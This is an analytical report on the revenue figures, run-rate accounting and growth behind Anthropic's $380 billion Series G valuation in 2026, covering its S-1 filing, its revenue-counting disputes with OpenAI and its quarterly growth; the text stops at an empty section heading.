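# Revenue growth and enterprise adoption behind Anthropic's $380 billion valuation

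## Anthropic's business and the February 2026 funding round

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five others founded it in 2021. In March 2023 it launched Claude, a family of AI models that read and write text and computer code. People use Claude directly, as a chatbot or a programming assistant, and companies build it into their own software. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

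On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. It was then a private company with no duty to publish accounts, so outsiders had only the figures it chose to release. That changed on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. An S-1 contains audited annual accounts and a long list of risks, but the SEC does not vouch for its contents. Anthropic (2026) noted on the day of the filing that it could not sell the shares until the registration took effect. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an amended version, filed within days, added third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million.

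### How Anthropic charges

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use. Claude processes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word memo is roughly 1,000 tokens. A company that wants Claude inside its own product connects to it through the API (application programming interface), which lets the company's software send work to Claude and receive the result. An insurer's software might send a claim file with a question and get back a summary. The insurer pays for the tokens in both the file and the summary.

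Agents multiply the number of tokens a customer uses. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools and files, with little supervision. Given a one-line instruction to fix a bug, it reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, using tokens at every step. A customer that moves from asking Claude questions to giving it whole tasks can therefore spend far more without adding users.

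Anthropic also sells subscriptions, which provide a set allowance of use for a fixed fee. Claude Pro is for individuals, and Claude for Work and Claude for Enterprise are for teams and large organisations. Businesses can subscribe to Claude Code, the programming agent that Anthropic released to the public in May 2025.

Cloud marketplaces are mainly a sales channel rather than a separate set of prices. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power, and each runs a store (Bedrock, Vertex AI and Foundry respectively) where its customers can also buy Claude. A bank that already has a contract with Amazon can start using Claude without negotiating a new one with Anthropic. The cloud company keeps a share of the sale.

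The S-1 later showed how much revenue came through these channels. Enterprise customers paying by consumption accounted for about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Nearly half of revenue passed through the three cloud marketplaces (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The two shares overlap, since a customer on Bedrock also pays by the token. Advertising contributed nothing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Anthropic's income therefore depends mainly on how much businesses use Claude each month. Because a customer that uses Claude less immediately pays less, it is riskier to project a year's revenue from one good month.

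### The terms of the Series G

Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the American investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's Series G round in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) named five co-leads: D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. More than thirty other investors joined, including Sequoia Capital, Temasek, Fidelity and funds affiliated with BlackRock. Anthropic said it would spend the money on research, products and computing infrastructure.

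The chipmaker Nvidia had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. The $30 billion Series G included part of those sums, but Anthropic did not disclose how much. In the November announcement, Anthropic (2025) also committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud, running on Nvidia's chips. Both companies therefore stood to gain from Anthropic's spending whatever happened to its shares, so their investment is weaker evidence for the price than a purely financial investor's would be. GIC and Coatue were financial investors. Both already owned Anthropic shares, which gave them some interest in a higher price, but a higher price also meant fewer new shares for their money.

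The $380 billion is a post-money valuation, which counts the new cash as part of the company. The pre-money valuation, the value that buyer and seller put on the business before the cash arrives, was $350 billion. The sum is simple:

$350 billion + $30 billion = $380 billion

The new investors put in $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, which gives them 7.9% of the company. The post-money valuation is the right denominator because it includes the new shares. Dividing by the pre-money valuation would overstate their stake at 8.6%.

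*Anthropic IPO*, from the share-trading platform Forge, lists nearly all of the Series G stock at $259.14 a share. At that price, Anthropic's $350 billion valuation before the investment implies about 1.35 billion shares. The $30 billion investment buys about 116 million more, bringing the total to roughly 1.47 billion shares worth $380 billion. Forge also lists some $780 million of Series G stock at $233.22 and $20.93 a share, probably because earlier loans to Anthropic turned into shares on terms fixed in advance. With those cheaper shares included, the holders of Series G stock ended up with closer to 9% of the company.

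Investors paid $30 billion for about 8% of Anthropic, and the $380 billion valuation assumes that every other share is worth as much as the new ones sold for. Stock markets value listed companies the same way, applying the latest price to every share even though only a small fraction trade on a given day. This is reasonable when shares are alike and anyone may trade them, but neither condition fully held here. The Series G shares carry a liquidation preference, a right to take back the purchase price before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or wound up. If Anthropic were later sold for $100 billion, the Series G investors could reclaim their $30 billion instead of accepting 8% of the proceeds. Employees' ordinary shares lack this protection and should be worth somewhat less. Anthropic also treats unapproved sales of its stock as void, so investors who thought the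 price too high had no open market in which to act on that view. In early February, Anthropic was arranging for some employees to sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, which gives another indication of what holders would accept, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026).

Investors were discussing a $350 billion pre-money valuation at least five weeks before Anthropic published the revenue figure that was then compared with it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that by 7 January Anthropic was in talks to raise $10 billion at that valuation, with GIC and Coatue planning to lead. The expected sum had passed $20 billion by 4 February, and the final sum was $30 billion. Anthropic met the extra demand by selling more shares at the same price, so the post-money valuation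 rose from a prospective $360 billion to $380 billion only because the company raised more cash.

Five months earlier, on 2 September 2025, Anthropic had closed its Series F, raising $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion in a round led by ICONIQ. The company's valuation slightly more than doubled between the two rounds. Series F investors gained less, because part of that increase came from new shares. The price per share rose 84%, from $140.97 to $259.14. Revenue grew faster than both the valuation and the share price. Anthropic (2025) reported run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of over $5 billion in August 2025, and by February the figure was $14 billion. The valuation fell from nearly 37 times run-rate revenue in the Series F to about 27 times in the Series G, so revenue growth accounts for the whole increase in valuation.

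### The case for the price

Anthropic and its investors published claims about the business, but no formal argument for the $380 billion valuation. This report arranges those claims into a case with six premises, using figures and quotations from Anthropic and its investors.

1. Revenue was running at $14 billion a year. Anthropic gave this as run-rate revenue, a measure of pace and not of money earned over twelve months.

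2. Revenue was growing tenfold a year. Anthropic described its run rate as "growing over 10x annually" in each of the three years since its first sale.

3. The money came from businesses that stay and spend more. The number of customers spending over $100,000 a year had risen sevenfold in a year. Those spending over $1 million had gone from a dozen to more than 500 in two years, and eight of the ten largest American companies on the Fortune list were customers. Businesses that began with one use of Claude were "expanding their integrations across their organizations".

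4. Coding showed that the demand was real. Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than doubling since the start of 2026, and businesses accounted for over half of it. Anthropic also cited an estimate that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the site where most open programming projects keep their work.

5. The same tools would spread to other office work. In January Anthropic had launched Cowork, which applies Claude Code's abilities to general office tasks, with eleven plugins, packages that fit Claude to a particular job such as sales, law or finance. It wrote that the capabilities behind its coding success were "unlocking other new categories of work".

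6. The revenue would become profit. Anthropic's announcement contained nothing on this. The premise comes from Coatue, whose January slides for prospective investors reached the journalist Eric Newcomer. As Newcomer (2026), in *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030*, reported, the firm expected Anthropic to lose $14 billion on $18 billion of revenue in 2026, and to make $48 billion on $200 billion of revenue by 2031. Both results are EBITDA, earnings before interest, tax and the write-down of long-lived assets.

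These premises were meant to support the conclusion that $380 billion, about 27 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $14 billion, was a fair price for the company.

The first premise alone does not support that conclusion. Coatue's projection for 2031 implies an EBITDA margin of 24%. At that margin, Anthropic's February 2026 revenue of $14 billion a year would have produced about $3.4 billion in annual EBITDA, and a buyer of the whole company would have needed more than a century to earn back $380 billion. The valuation therefore depended mostly on growth, and the third, fourth and fifth premises are reasons to expect that growth to continue.

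Investors were not counting on another year of the tenfold growth that Anthropic advertised. Coatue's slides projected run-rate revenue of $30 billion at the end of 2026, a little over twice the February figure, and $224 billion in 2031, or growth of roughly 50% a year in between. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic closes $30B round after annualized revenue tops $14B* (2026) reports that Anthropic also expected $30 billion by year-end. The investment case could therefore survive a sharp slowdown in growth. It was more vulnerable to a failure of the sixth premise, because Coatue reached its 2030 valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about five times the Series G price, by applying a multiple of 41 to the following year's forecast EBITDA. At that multiple, halving the forecast profits would also halve the valuation.

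In February, almost all the evidence for the first five premises came from Anthropic's announcement of the round. GIC (2026) published its own statement, but its growth and customer figures match Anthropic's, in places word for word, and the press coverage that day drew on the same announcement. The investors had presumably seen more in private than they repeated in public. Coatue's slides show a little of that private information, but Coatue made them to persuade other people to invest.

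## Run-rate revenue and what the $14 billion measured

Anthropic's $14 billion figure was run-rate revenue, a short period's sales scaled up to a full year. Its revenue for 2025, the year before its Series G, was $4.6 billion, according to the S-1 figures in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Investors in a fast-growing company have good reason to want a run-rate figure, because last year's accounts describe a much smaller business than the one they are buying into. But no accounting standard defines run-rate revenue, so the company chooses the period, which sales count and when to publish.

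### Run-rate, recognised, recurring and contracted revenue

Recognised revenue follows accounting rules. A company records a sale in the period when it delivers the service, regardless of when the customer signs or pays, and an auditor checks the annual total. Annual recurring revenue (ARR), a measure from the subscription software business, is the yearly value of all current subscriptions, assuming customers renew. Contracted revenue not yet earned is money that customers have committed to pay for services the company has not yet delivered.

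Suppose an insurer signs a three-year contract on 1 January for a fixed $1 million a month. By 31 March the supplier has recognised $3 million of revenue and has another $33 million contracted but not yet earned. Its ARR and run rate from the insurer are both $12 million. If the insurer instead pays by the token without a contract and spends $1 million a month, recognised revenue is still $3 million and the run rate is still $12 million. But the supplier has no contracted future revenue and, strictly, no ARR, because the insurer has not committed to any further spending.

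Most of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who paid by the token, but journalists often called its run rate annual recurring revenue (ARR), as Fortune (2026) did. That label suggests renewing subscriptions, which Anthropic mostly did not have. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* observes that private companies' methods for calculating ARR are so opaque that rivals can easily attack the result. Companies usually calculate run rates by annualising recent revenue, but sometimes they annualise recent bookings, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out. Bookings are signed orders, so a run rate based on them can include customers who have not yet used the product.

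### Anthropic's formula

Anthropic's run rate rests on usage and subscriptions, not on bookings. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, sets out the method from the second amendment to the S-1, which Anthropic filed in November 2026:

run-rate revenue = (usage fees of the last 28 days × 13) + (monthly subscription fees × 12)

Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, a day short of a year. A 28-day window also helps because it always contains four weekends, when businesses use Claude less. Multiplying a calendar month's revenue by twelve would be cruder, since a company with steady daily sales would report a run rate 11% higher in March than in February because March has three more days.

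EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) describes the same calculation and adds that it relies on internal data no outside party has verified. The run rate is therefore unaudited, although it appears in a document with audited annual accounts. According to Ehsan, Anthropic also cautions in the filing that run-rate revenue is neither a forecast nor a substitute for revenue under US accounting rules, and that holidays can affect it. The 28 days to 31 December include Christmas. If Anthropic used this formula for its end-of-2025 run rate of about $9 billion, a quiet fortnight may have lowered that figure and made the rise to $14 billion six weeks later look steeper than it was.

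The run rate can also include sales to customers who Anthropic later finds were breaking its usage policies. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that such customers provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026. If the same share applied in February, they accounted for $700 million to $1 billion of the $14 billion. These sales were real, but Anthropic could not count on them continuing if it enforced its policies.

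One customer's overspending can also inflate a run rate. In May 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) repeated an anonymous account from the news site Axios of a company that spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. Willison calculated that this would add $6 billion to a run rate. It would add $6.5 billion under Anthropic's formula if all the spending fell within the 28 days, even though the customer would presumably set a limit before the next month. Nothing suggests that an accident of this size affected the February figure.

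Anthropic probably used this formula in February, since companies have reason to keep such a measure consistent, but neither Karen Kwok's report for Reuters Breakingviews nor the November filing establishes this. Anthropic announced on 12 February, "Today, our run-rate revenue is $14 billion", but did not explain the calculation. The formula first surfaced on 31 May, when Willison quoted Kwok's report, which attributed it to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Two days earlier, Willison had assumed that Anthropic multiplied its latest month's revenue by twelve, as companies typically do.

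Those two methods give modestly different results. Between the end of December and 12 February, Anthropic's run rate rose by about 1% a day. January's sales came on average two weeks earlier than those in the 28 days to 12 February, so twelve times January's sales would have been about a tenth, or some $1.5 billion, lower. A run rate based on a single week or day would have been higher than either and given a busy week far more weight.

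The accounts offer a rough check on the February figure. Anthropic recognised $4.73 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. It had put its run rate at about $9 billion at the end of December, $14 billion on 12 February and over $30 billion on 6 April. If each of those figures reflects the average pace over the preceding four weeks, a smooth curve through them gives sales of about $4.7 billion from January to March. The match is close, but it does not confirm the February figure very precisely, because a true figure of $12 billion on 12 February would have lowered the quarter's total by only about $300 million. It still makes it unlikely that Anthropic based the $14 billion on unsigned deals, unused orders or a single unusual day.

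### When usage doubles, and when it halves

Even an accurate run rate can differ greatly from recognised revenue. Suppose an invented company sells AI both by the token and by subscription. Over a 91-day quarter, its customers' usage rises in a straight line from $1 million a day to $2 million a day, while subscriptions bring in a steady $5 million a month. The right-hand column of the table shows the same quarter in reverse, with usage falling from $2 million a day to $1 million.

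| | Usage doubles | Usage halves |
|---|---:|---:|
| Usage fees, last 28 days | $51.7m | $32.3m |
| Usage fees × 13 | $672m | $420m |
| Monthly subscriptions × 12 | $60m | $60m |
| **Run-rate revenue at quarter's end** | **$732m** | **$480m** |
| Recognised revenue for the quarter | $151.5m | $151.5m |
| Recognised revenue × 4 | $606m | $606m |
| Run rate compared with recognised revenue × 4 | 21% higher | 21% lower |

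The company recognises the same revenue in both quarters because the accounts add up all 91 days regardless of order. The run rate depends on the last 28 days of usage, so it responds sooner to a rise or a fall. When usage doubles, the run rate is 21% above four times the quarter's revenue. The gap is wider when the run rate is compared with the past year's revenue. If usage had stayed at $1 million a day through the three earlier quarters, the company would have recognised $469.5 million over twelve months, and its run rate would be 56% above that.

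The run-rate formula does not favour high numbers. An investor would learn of the second company's trouble sooner from its run rate than from its accounts. But a private company chooses when to publish its run rate, and can wait if its usage has fallen. Before the S-1, Anthropic had no duty to report its run rate, and the figures it released in February, April and May 2026 were each a new high.

People who treat a run rate as next year's revenue are misled most when revenue falls after the announcement. Suppose the first company announces a run rate of $732 million and raises money on it. Over the next quarter, usage falls back to $1 million a day and stays there. In the twelve months after the announcement, the company recognises $469.5 million, 36% less than the announced figure, although that figure was accurate on the day. Customers who pay by the token can cut their spending at once,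 whereas annual subscriptions would have kept much of the lost revenue coming in until the contracts ran out.

The gap in Anthropic's own later figures was usually smaller than in this example. Ehsan calculates that the run rate was about $71 billion on 30 September 2026, about 5% above the $67.8 billion obtained by multiplying that quarter's recognised revenue by four. A month later the run rate was $81 billion, 19% above the same annualised figure, but most of that wider gap came from comparing October's sales with those of July to September. February's gap was much larger, with the $14 billion run rate at three times 2025 revenue, because growth was faster and 2025 was the only full year available for comparison.

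### Gross and net revenue

A run rate also depends on how much of each sale the company counts as revenue. Suppose a bank buys $100 worth of Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud marketplace, and Amazon keeps a hypothetical $15. Anthropic could count the sale gross, with $100 as revenue and $15 as an expense, or net, with $85 as revenue. If the computing costs $40, the profit is $45 under both methods.

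Only the ratios change. A profit of $45 is 45% of gross revenue but 53% of net revenue. Investors often express a company's price as a multiple of its revenue, and at any given price that multiple is lower when revenue is counted gross. Gross counting therefore makes a company look larger and cheaper for its size, but less profitable per dollar of sales.

*Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Anthropic counts sales through cloud marketplaces gross in its S-1, which matters because nearly half of its revenue comes through them. *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (Axios, 2026) had described the same practice in September. Anthropic records the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI, by contrast, records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft.

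OpenAI had already raised the difference in April 2026. In a staff memo obtained by The Verge and quoted by Gizmodo, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic of using "accounting treatment that makes revenue look bigger than it is". She put the overstatement at about $8 billion, when Anthropic's stated run rate was about $30 billion. According to Morningstar, the complaint concerned the revenue that Anthropic shares with Amazon and Google, which are also investors in Anthropic.

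Under US accounting rules, a company reports revenue gross if it is the principal in a sale and net if it is the agent. The principal controls the product or service before the customer receives it, while an agent arranges for someone else to provide it. A supermarket that buys soup and resells it is a principal and counts the full shelf price as revenue. A travel website that passes a booking on to a hotel is usually an agent and counts only its commission. When a company's role is unclear, accountants look at who is responsible for delivering what the customer was promised, who bears the risk of unsold stock and who sets the price.

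Anthropic treats itself as the principal and the cloud company as its agent. The S-1 partly supports this. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, quotes Anthropic's plan to establish "direct contractual relationships with our customers" while paying each cloud company a fee. If the bank has a contract with Anthropic for Claude, and Anthropic must make Claude work, then Amazon's $15 looks like a sales commission. Dresser's side could answer that the bank found Claude in Amazon's store, pays Amazon's bill and runs its work in Amazon's data centres. Those facts would support Dresser's side more strongly if Amazon were also responsible to the bank for the model.

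OpenAI's practice does not show that Anthropic's is wrong. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models as its own service, which makes it easier to see Microsoft as the principal in those sales. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that even two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC. The SEC's correspondence with Anthropic should eventually show how the company defended its choice.

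Dresser's $8 billion estimate looks too high. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net counting would reduce its revenue by 6% to 10%. If about half of revenue comes through marketplaces, the cloud companies keep roughly 12% to 20% of each sale they handle. Dresser's figure is 27% of $30 billion. At that share of marketplace sales, the cloud companies would have to keep more than half of each sale for fees alone to explain it. A commission that large is hard to believe, unless marketplaces accounted for much more of Anthropic's revenue in April than over the first half of the year, or the $8 billion included other adjustments. Neither estimate comes from a neutral party, since one is from an unnamed source who may well want Anthropic to look good and the other is from the sales chief of its main competitor.

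On the lower estimate, Anthropic's February run rate would have been $12.6 billion to $13.2 billion net, and the Series G price would have been 29 or 30 times revenue instead of 27, which makes little difference to the case for the price. If Dresser's proportion held in February, the run rate would have been $10.3 billion and the multiple 37, the same level as the Series F five months earlier. The apparent fall in what investors paid for each dollar of revenue would then disappear, unless the Series F figure needed the same correction.

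### Krishna Rao's court declaration

In a sworn court declaration filed on 9 March 2026, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, gave the company's total revenue "to date" as "exceeding $5 billion", a much smaller number than the $14 billion run rate. Anthropic had sued that day because the Pentagon had placed it on a national security blacklist after a dispute over how the military could use Claude, and it wanted the court to stop the blacklisting. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* gives the case as Anthropic v. US Department of War, in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

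By then Anthropic was publicly claiming a run rate of $19 billion. The technology writer Ed Zitron compared the two figures, and *Anthropic's Revenue Discrepancy*, by jorisw, summarises his article as exposing an inconsistency between what Anthropic told the public and what it told a court under oath. The summary calls the $19 billion "revenue". If that means revenue already earned over a year, the figures contradict each other, because a company cannot have earned $19 billion in a year and little more than $5 billion in its lifetime.

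But a run rate of $14 billion requires only about $1.1 billion of sales in four weeks. A company can reach that level having earned very little before, provided it has grown fast enough. The mathematics is simple for steady growth. If a company's pace of sales has always risen tenfold a year and now stands at R, its lifetime revenue is R divided by the natural logarithm of 10, which is about 2.3:

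$14 billion ÷ 2.3 = $6.1 billion

A company that had grown tenfold a year, as Anthropic claimed, would reach a $14 billion run rate with only about $6 billion in lifetime revenue, about nine tenths of it from the most recent twelve months. A much larger lifetime total would have been less consistent with the growth claim.

Anthropic's actual history is close to this pattern. IANS reports S-1 revenue figures of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.6 billion for 2025. They add up to $5.03 billion, with 92% coming from 2025. Sales in the first six weeks of 2026 would have brought the lifetime total to about $6.5 billion by the Series G announcement.

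Rao's declaration also makes more sense if the run rate was high. Rao used it to show the court how much the blacklisting could cost, and estimated that it could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. A business that had taken three years to earn $5 billion could lose multiple billions in one year only if it was now selling far faster.

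Rao's "exceeding $5 billion" was probably Anthropic's lifetime revenue through the end of 2025, the last year for which it had complete accounts. The wording was accurate, but the figure was well out of date by 9 March. Anthropic had earned nearly $3 billion more by then, for a lifetime total of about $8 billion, as estimated from the same curve that reproduces the first quarter's revenue.

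## How fast revenue grew before and after the round

Anthropic's run rate rose from about $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $14 billion at the Series G, and to about $81 billion by 31 October 2026. The table lists these figures alongside recognised revenue. The fourth column shows each quarter's growth over the previous quarter, and the last shows the quarter's revenue divided by revenue in the same quarter a year earlier.

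| Quarter | Run rate announced or reported | Recognised revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Multiple of a year earlier |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q4 2024 | $1bn (end of December) | about $200m (estimate) | | |
| Q1 2025 | $1.4bn (early March) | $376m | about 90% | |
| Q2 2025 | $3bn (early June) | $787m | 109% | |
| Q3 2025 | $4bn (July), over $5bn (August) | $1,382m | 76% | |
| Q4 2025 | about $9bn (end of December) | $2,040m | 48% | about 10 |
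| Q1 2026 | $14bn (12 February), $19bn (early March) | $4,731m | 132% | 12.6 |
| Q2 2026 | over $30bn (6 April), $47bn (May) | $11,555m | 144% | 14.7 |
| Q3 2026 | $65bn (July), about $71bn (30 September) | $16,956m | 47% | 12.3 |
| Q4 2026 | about $81bn (31 October) | | | |

Most of the run rates from August 2025 onwards come from Anthropic itself. The earlier ones come from press reports, and there is no evidence that they use the 28-day formula in the S-1. *Anthropic's Annualized Revenue Reaches $1.4 Billion* (PYMNTS) took the first two from The Information, and *How Anthropic managed to triple its revenue in 5 months* (Gülen, 2025) took the $3 billion figure from Reuters. *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (Axios, 2026) took the $65 billion figure from Bloomberg, and Ehsan calculated the figure for 30 September.

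The revenue column is more reliable, though two of its entries come from subtraction and one is an estimate. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives S-1 revenue of $4,585 million for 2025 and $2,545 million for that year's first nine months, which leaves $2,040 million for the last quarter. Subtracting the second quarter (Fortune, 2026) and the third (Rijo) from the nine-month total leaves $376 million for the first. The estimate is for late 2024. Anthropic recognised $386 million in 2024 and ended the year at an annualised pace of about $1 billion, so if revenue grew smoothly, about $200 million of it came in the last three months.

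Anthropic's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 annualises to about $19 billion, a third more than the $14 billion run rate it announced on 12 February, halfway through the quarter. The gap is explained by growth after the announcement. Going by the run rates, Anthropic earned about two thirds of the quarter's revenue in the 47 days after 12 February, at an average pace of about $25 billion a year.

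### The claim of tenfold growth

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose ninefold, from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion at the end of 2025. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic hits $9B revenue run rate in 2025* (2026) said in January that this fell short of the tenfold path Dario Amodei had suggested. Six weeks after the year ended, Anthropic claimed growth of "over 10x annually" for three years running, which would have been wrong for the latest year if claimed at the end of 2025.

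The claim was true by 12 February. The run rate a year earlier was between the $1 billion of December 2024 and the $1.4 billion of early March 2025, probably near $1.25 billion, so it rose about elevenfold over the year. Even if it had already reached $1.4 billion, the rise would have been exactly tenfold.

The two earlier years are harder to check. *Anthropic Revenue Hit 14 Billion Run Rate by February 2026* (Walker, 2026) puts the run rate at $100 million in January 2023. That figure almost certainly belongs to January 2024, because Anthropic launched Claude two months after January 2023 and recognised only $41 million in all of 2023. A run rate of just under $100 million at the start of 2024 also fits that year's recognised revenue. Growth during 2024 was therefore close to tenfold, but the published figures are rounded too coarsely to tell whether it was above or below that. Anthropic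 began the first of the three years with no revenue, so any revenue that year counts as more than tenfold growth.

Recognised revenue grew at a similar rate. It rose 9.4 times from 2023 to 2024, even though Anthropic was selling for only part of 2023, and 11.9 times from 2024 to 2025. Revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was about ten times that of the last quarter of 2024. Whether growth was "over 10x" depends on which measure and week are used, though any exaggeration is small. "About 10x" would have been defensible on every measure.

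The annual multiple hides how much Anthropic's growth slowed during 2025, which matters more to a buyer. Quarterly growth fell from 109% to 76% to 48% over the last three quarters of the year. Growing tenfold a year at a steady rate requires 78% a quarter, so growth was well below that pace by the time investors were discussing a price of $350 billion. The run rate then rose by more than half in the six weeks to early February. An investor with access to the books at that point would have had to decide whether the slowdown or the jump was the better guide to future growth.

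### Forecasts made around the round

The forecasts from that winter put more weight on the slowing quarters and were far too low. The run rate passed $30 billion less than eight weeks after the round, a level that Coatue and, reportedly, Anthropic had not expected until the end of the year. Recognised revenue passed Coatue's full-year forecast of $18 billion in about the second week of July. If sales stay at October's level through November and December, revenue for the year will be about $54 billion, three times Coatue's forecast.

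Coatue's forecast of $18 billion in revenue for 2026 was reasonable given the 2025 accounts. Reaching it would have required growth of about 34% a quarter, below the 48% Anthropic recorded in the last quarter of 2025. Continued growth at 48% would have produced about $24 billion. Nothing in the accounts suggested that growth would exceed 130% in two successive quarters. Coatue was also trying to attract investors, but its forecast turned out too low, so it at least was not inflated to win them over.

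Simple extrapolation did better for a while. On the day of the round, Walker, writing for Carta, a company that keeps share registers for start-ups, asked whether Anthropic's run rate would be $150 billion in January 2027. With tenfold annual growth from $14 billion, the run rate would have been about $73 billion on 31 October 2026. It was actually $81 billion, but it had been much further ahead of that path in July. Reaching Walker's $150 billion would now require 85% growth in three months. At October's rate of about 14% a month, the run rate would reach about $120 billion by the end of January.

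Even forecasts made a few weeks ahead were too low. By the start of June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, Anthropic was projecting revenue of $10.9 billion for a quarter with a month left, and it recognised 6% more. Amodei made the boldest public prediction in a December 2025 interview, later quoted by Fortune (2026), when he called it "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. By August, Anthropic's reported run rate was higher than OpenAI's, though the two companies count sales through partners differently.

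### The slowdown in the third quarter of 2026

Revenue growth then fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to the amended filing cited in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The quarterly increase in revenue also shrank in dollars for the first time in the series, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, so the slowdown was not just an effect of growing from a larger base.

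The run rates make growth over the summer look weaker still, because a quarter's revenue can rise a lot from growth that happened in the quarter before. If Anthropic's sales had stayed at July's pace of $65 billion a year for all 92 days of the third quarter, it would have recognised about $16.4 billion, 42% more than in the second quarter. Growth up to some point in July therefore accounts for nearly all of the 47% increase. From then to the end of September, the run rate rose only about 9%, after more than tripling between early February and May.

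Price cuts account for a small part of the 97-point drop in growth. Anthropic wrote in the amended S-1 that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue compared with the second. Adding that back raises growth from 47% to 52%. The true effect may be smaller, because customers tend to use more when prices fall. Nolan suggests that Anthropic made these reductions in response to rivals' price cuts. If so, it may have lost more revenue from customers who left for a cheaper model, and the $600 million would not include that loss.

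Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, puts stronger rivals first among the explanations in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The article describes a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with others in practical use: users disliked three successive versions of Opus, the newer Fable model had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Some usage data fit this account. Sacra cites rankings from OpenRouter, a service developers use to access models from many companies. In the week to 18 August, OpenAI's low-priced GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter cautions that tokens do not translate directly into spending, and a cheap model looks bigger by tokens than by revenue.

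The split between metered use and subscriptions is better evidence because it comes from the accounts. Sacra puts consumption-based revenue at $26.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $13.1 billion of that came in the first half, so the third quarter brought in roughly as much as the first two combined. Subscriptions brought in about $3.7 billion in the third quarter, some 17% more than in the whole first half. Metered revenue evidently grew more slowly than subscription revenue. Customers can also drop metered use more quickly, so its slower growth is consistent with losing business to competitors, though cuts to token prices would have a similar effect.

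Mowshowitz also passes on claims that AI use dips in the third quarter, presumably because office workers are on holiday. The previous year gives this little support, since revenue rose 76% in the third quarter of 2025 and the run rate climbed from $4 billion in July to over $5 billion in August. Holidays may well have slowed Anthropic's growth in 2026, but it is hard to see why they would nearly halt it that summer when they had so little effect the summer before.

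Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing capacity rented at short notice, which it said cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. This suggests demand was not weak, since a company with idle machines would not rent more at a higher price. But Anthropic also needs computers to train new models, and it may have ordered the capacity in the spring, when sales were more than doubling each quarter.

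The run rate then rose by about $10 billion in October, more than it had gained between July and the end of September. Mowshowitz had predicted a fourth-quarter pick-up a few days before the month ended. Part of the rise may come from the calendar, because the 28 days to 30 September include Labor Day, when most American offices close. Losing one working day in twenty could have lowered September's figure by up to 5%, which is about a third of October's increase. The rest looks like a real recovery, though a single month is weak evidence. In the filing that disclosed the $81 billion, Anthropic warned that growth in its run rate would slow, possibly sharply.

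Investors who could already see the third-quarter figures still paid more than the expected $70 to $78 per share for Anthropic's new stock, according to a CNBC report cited in Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

### Growth as evidence about later years

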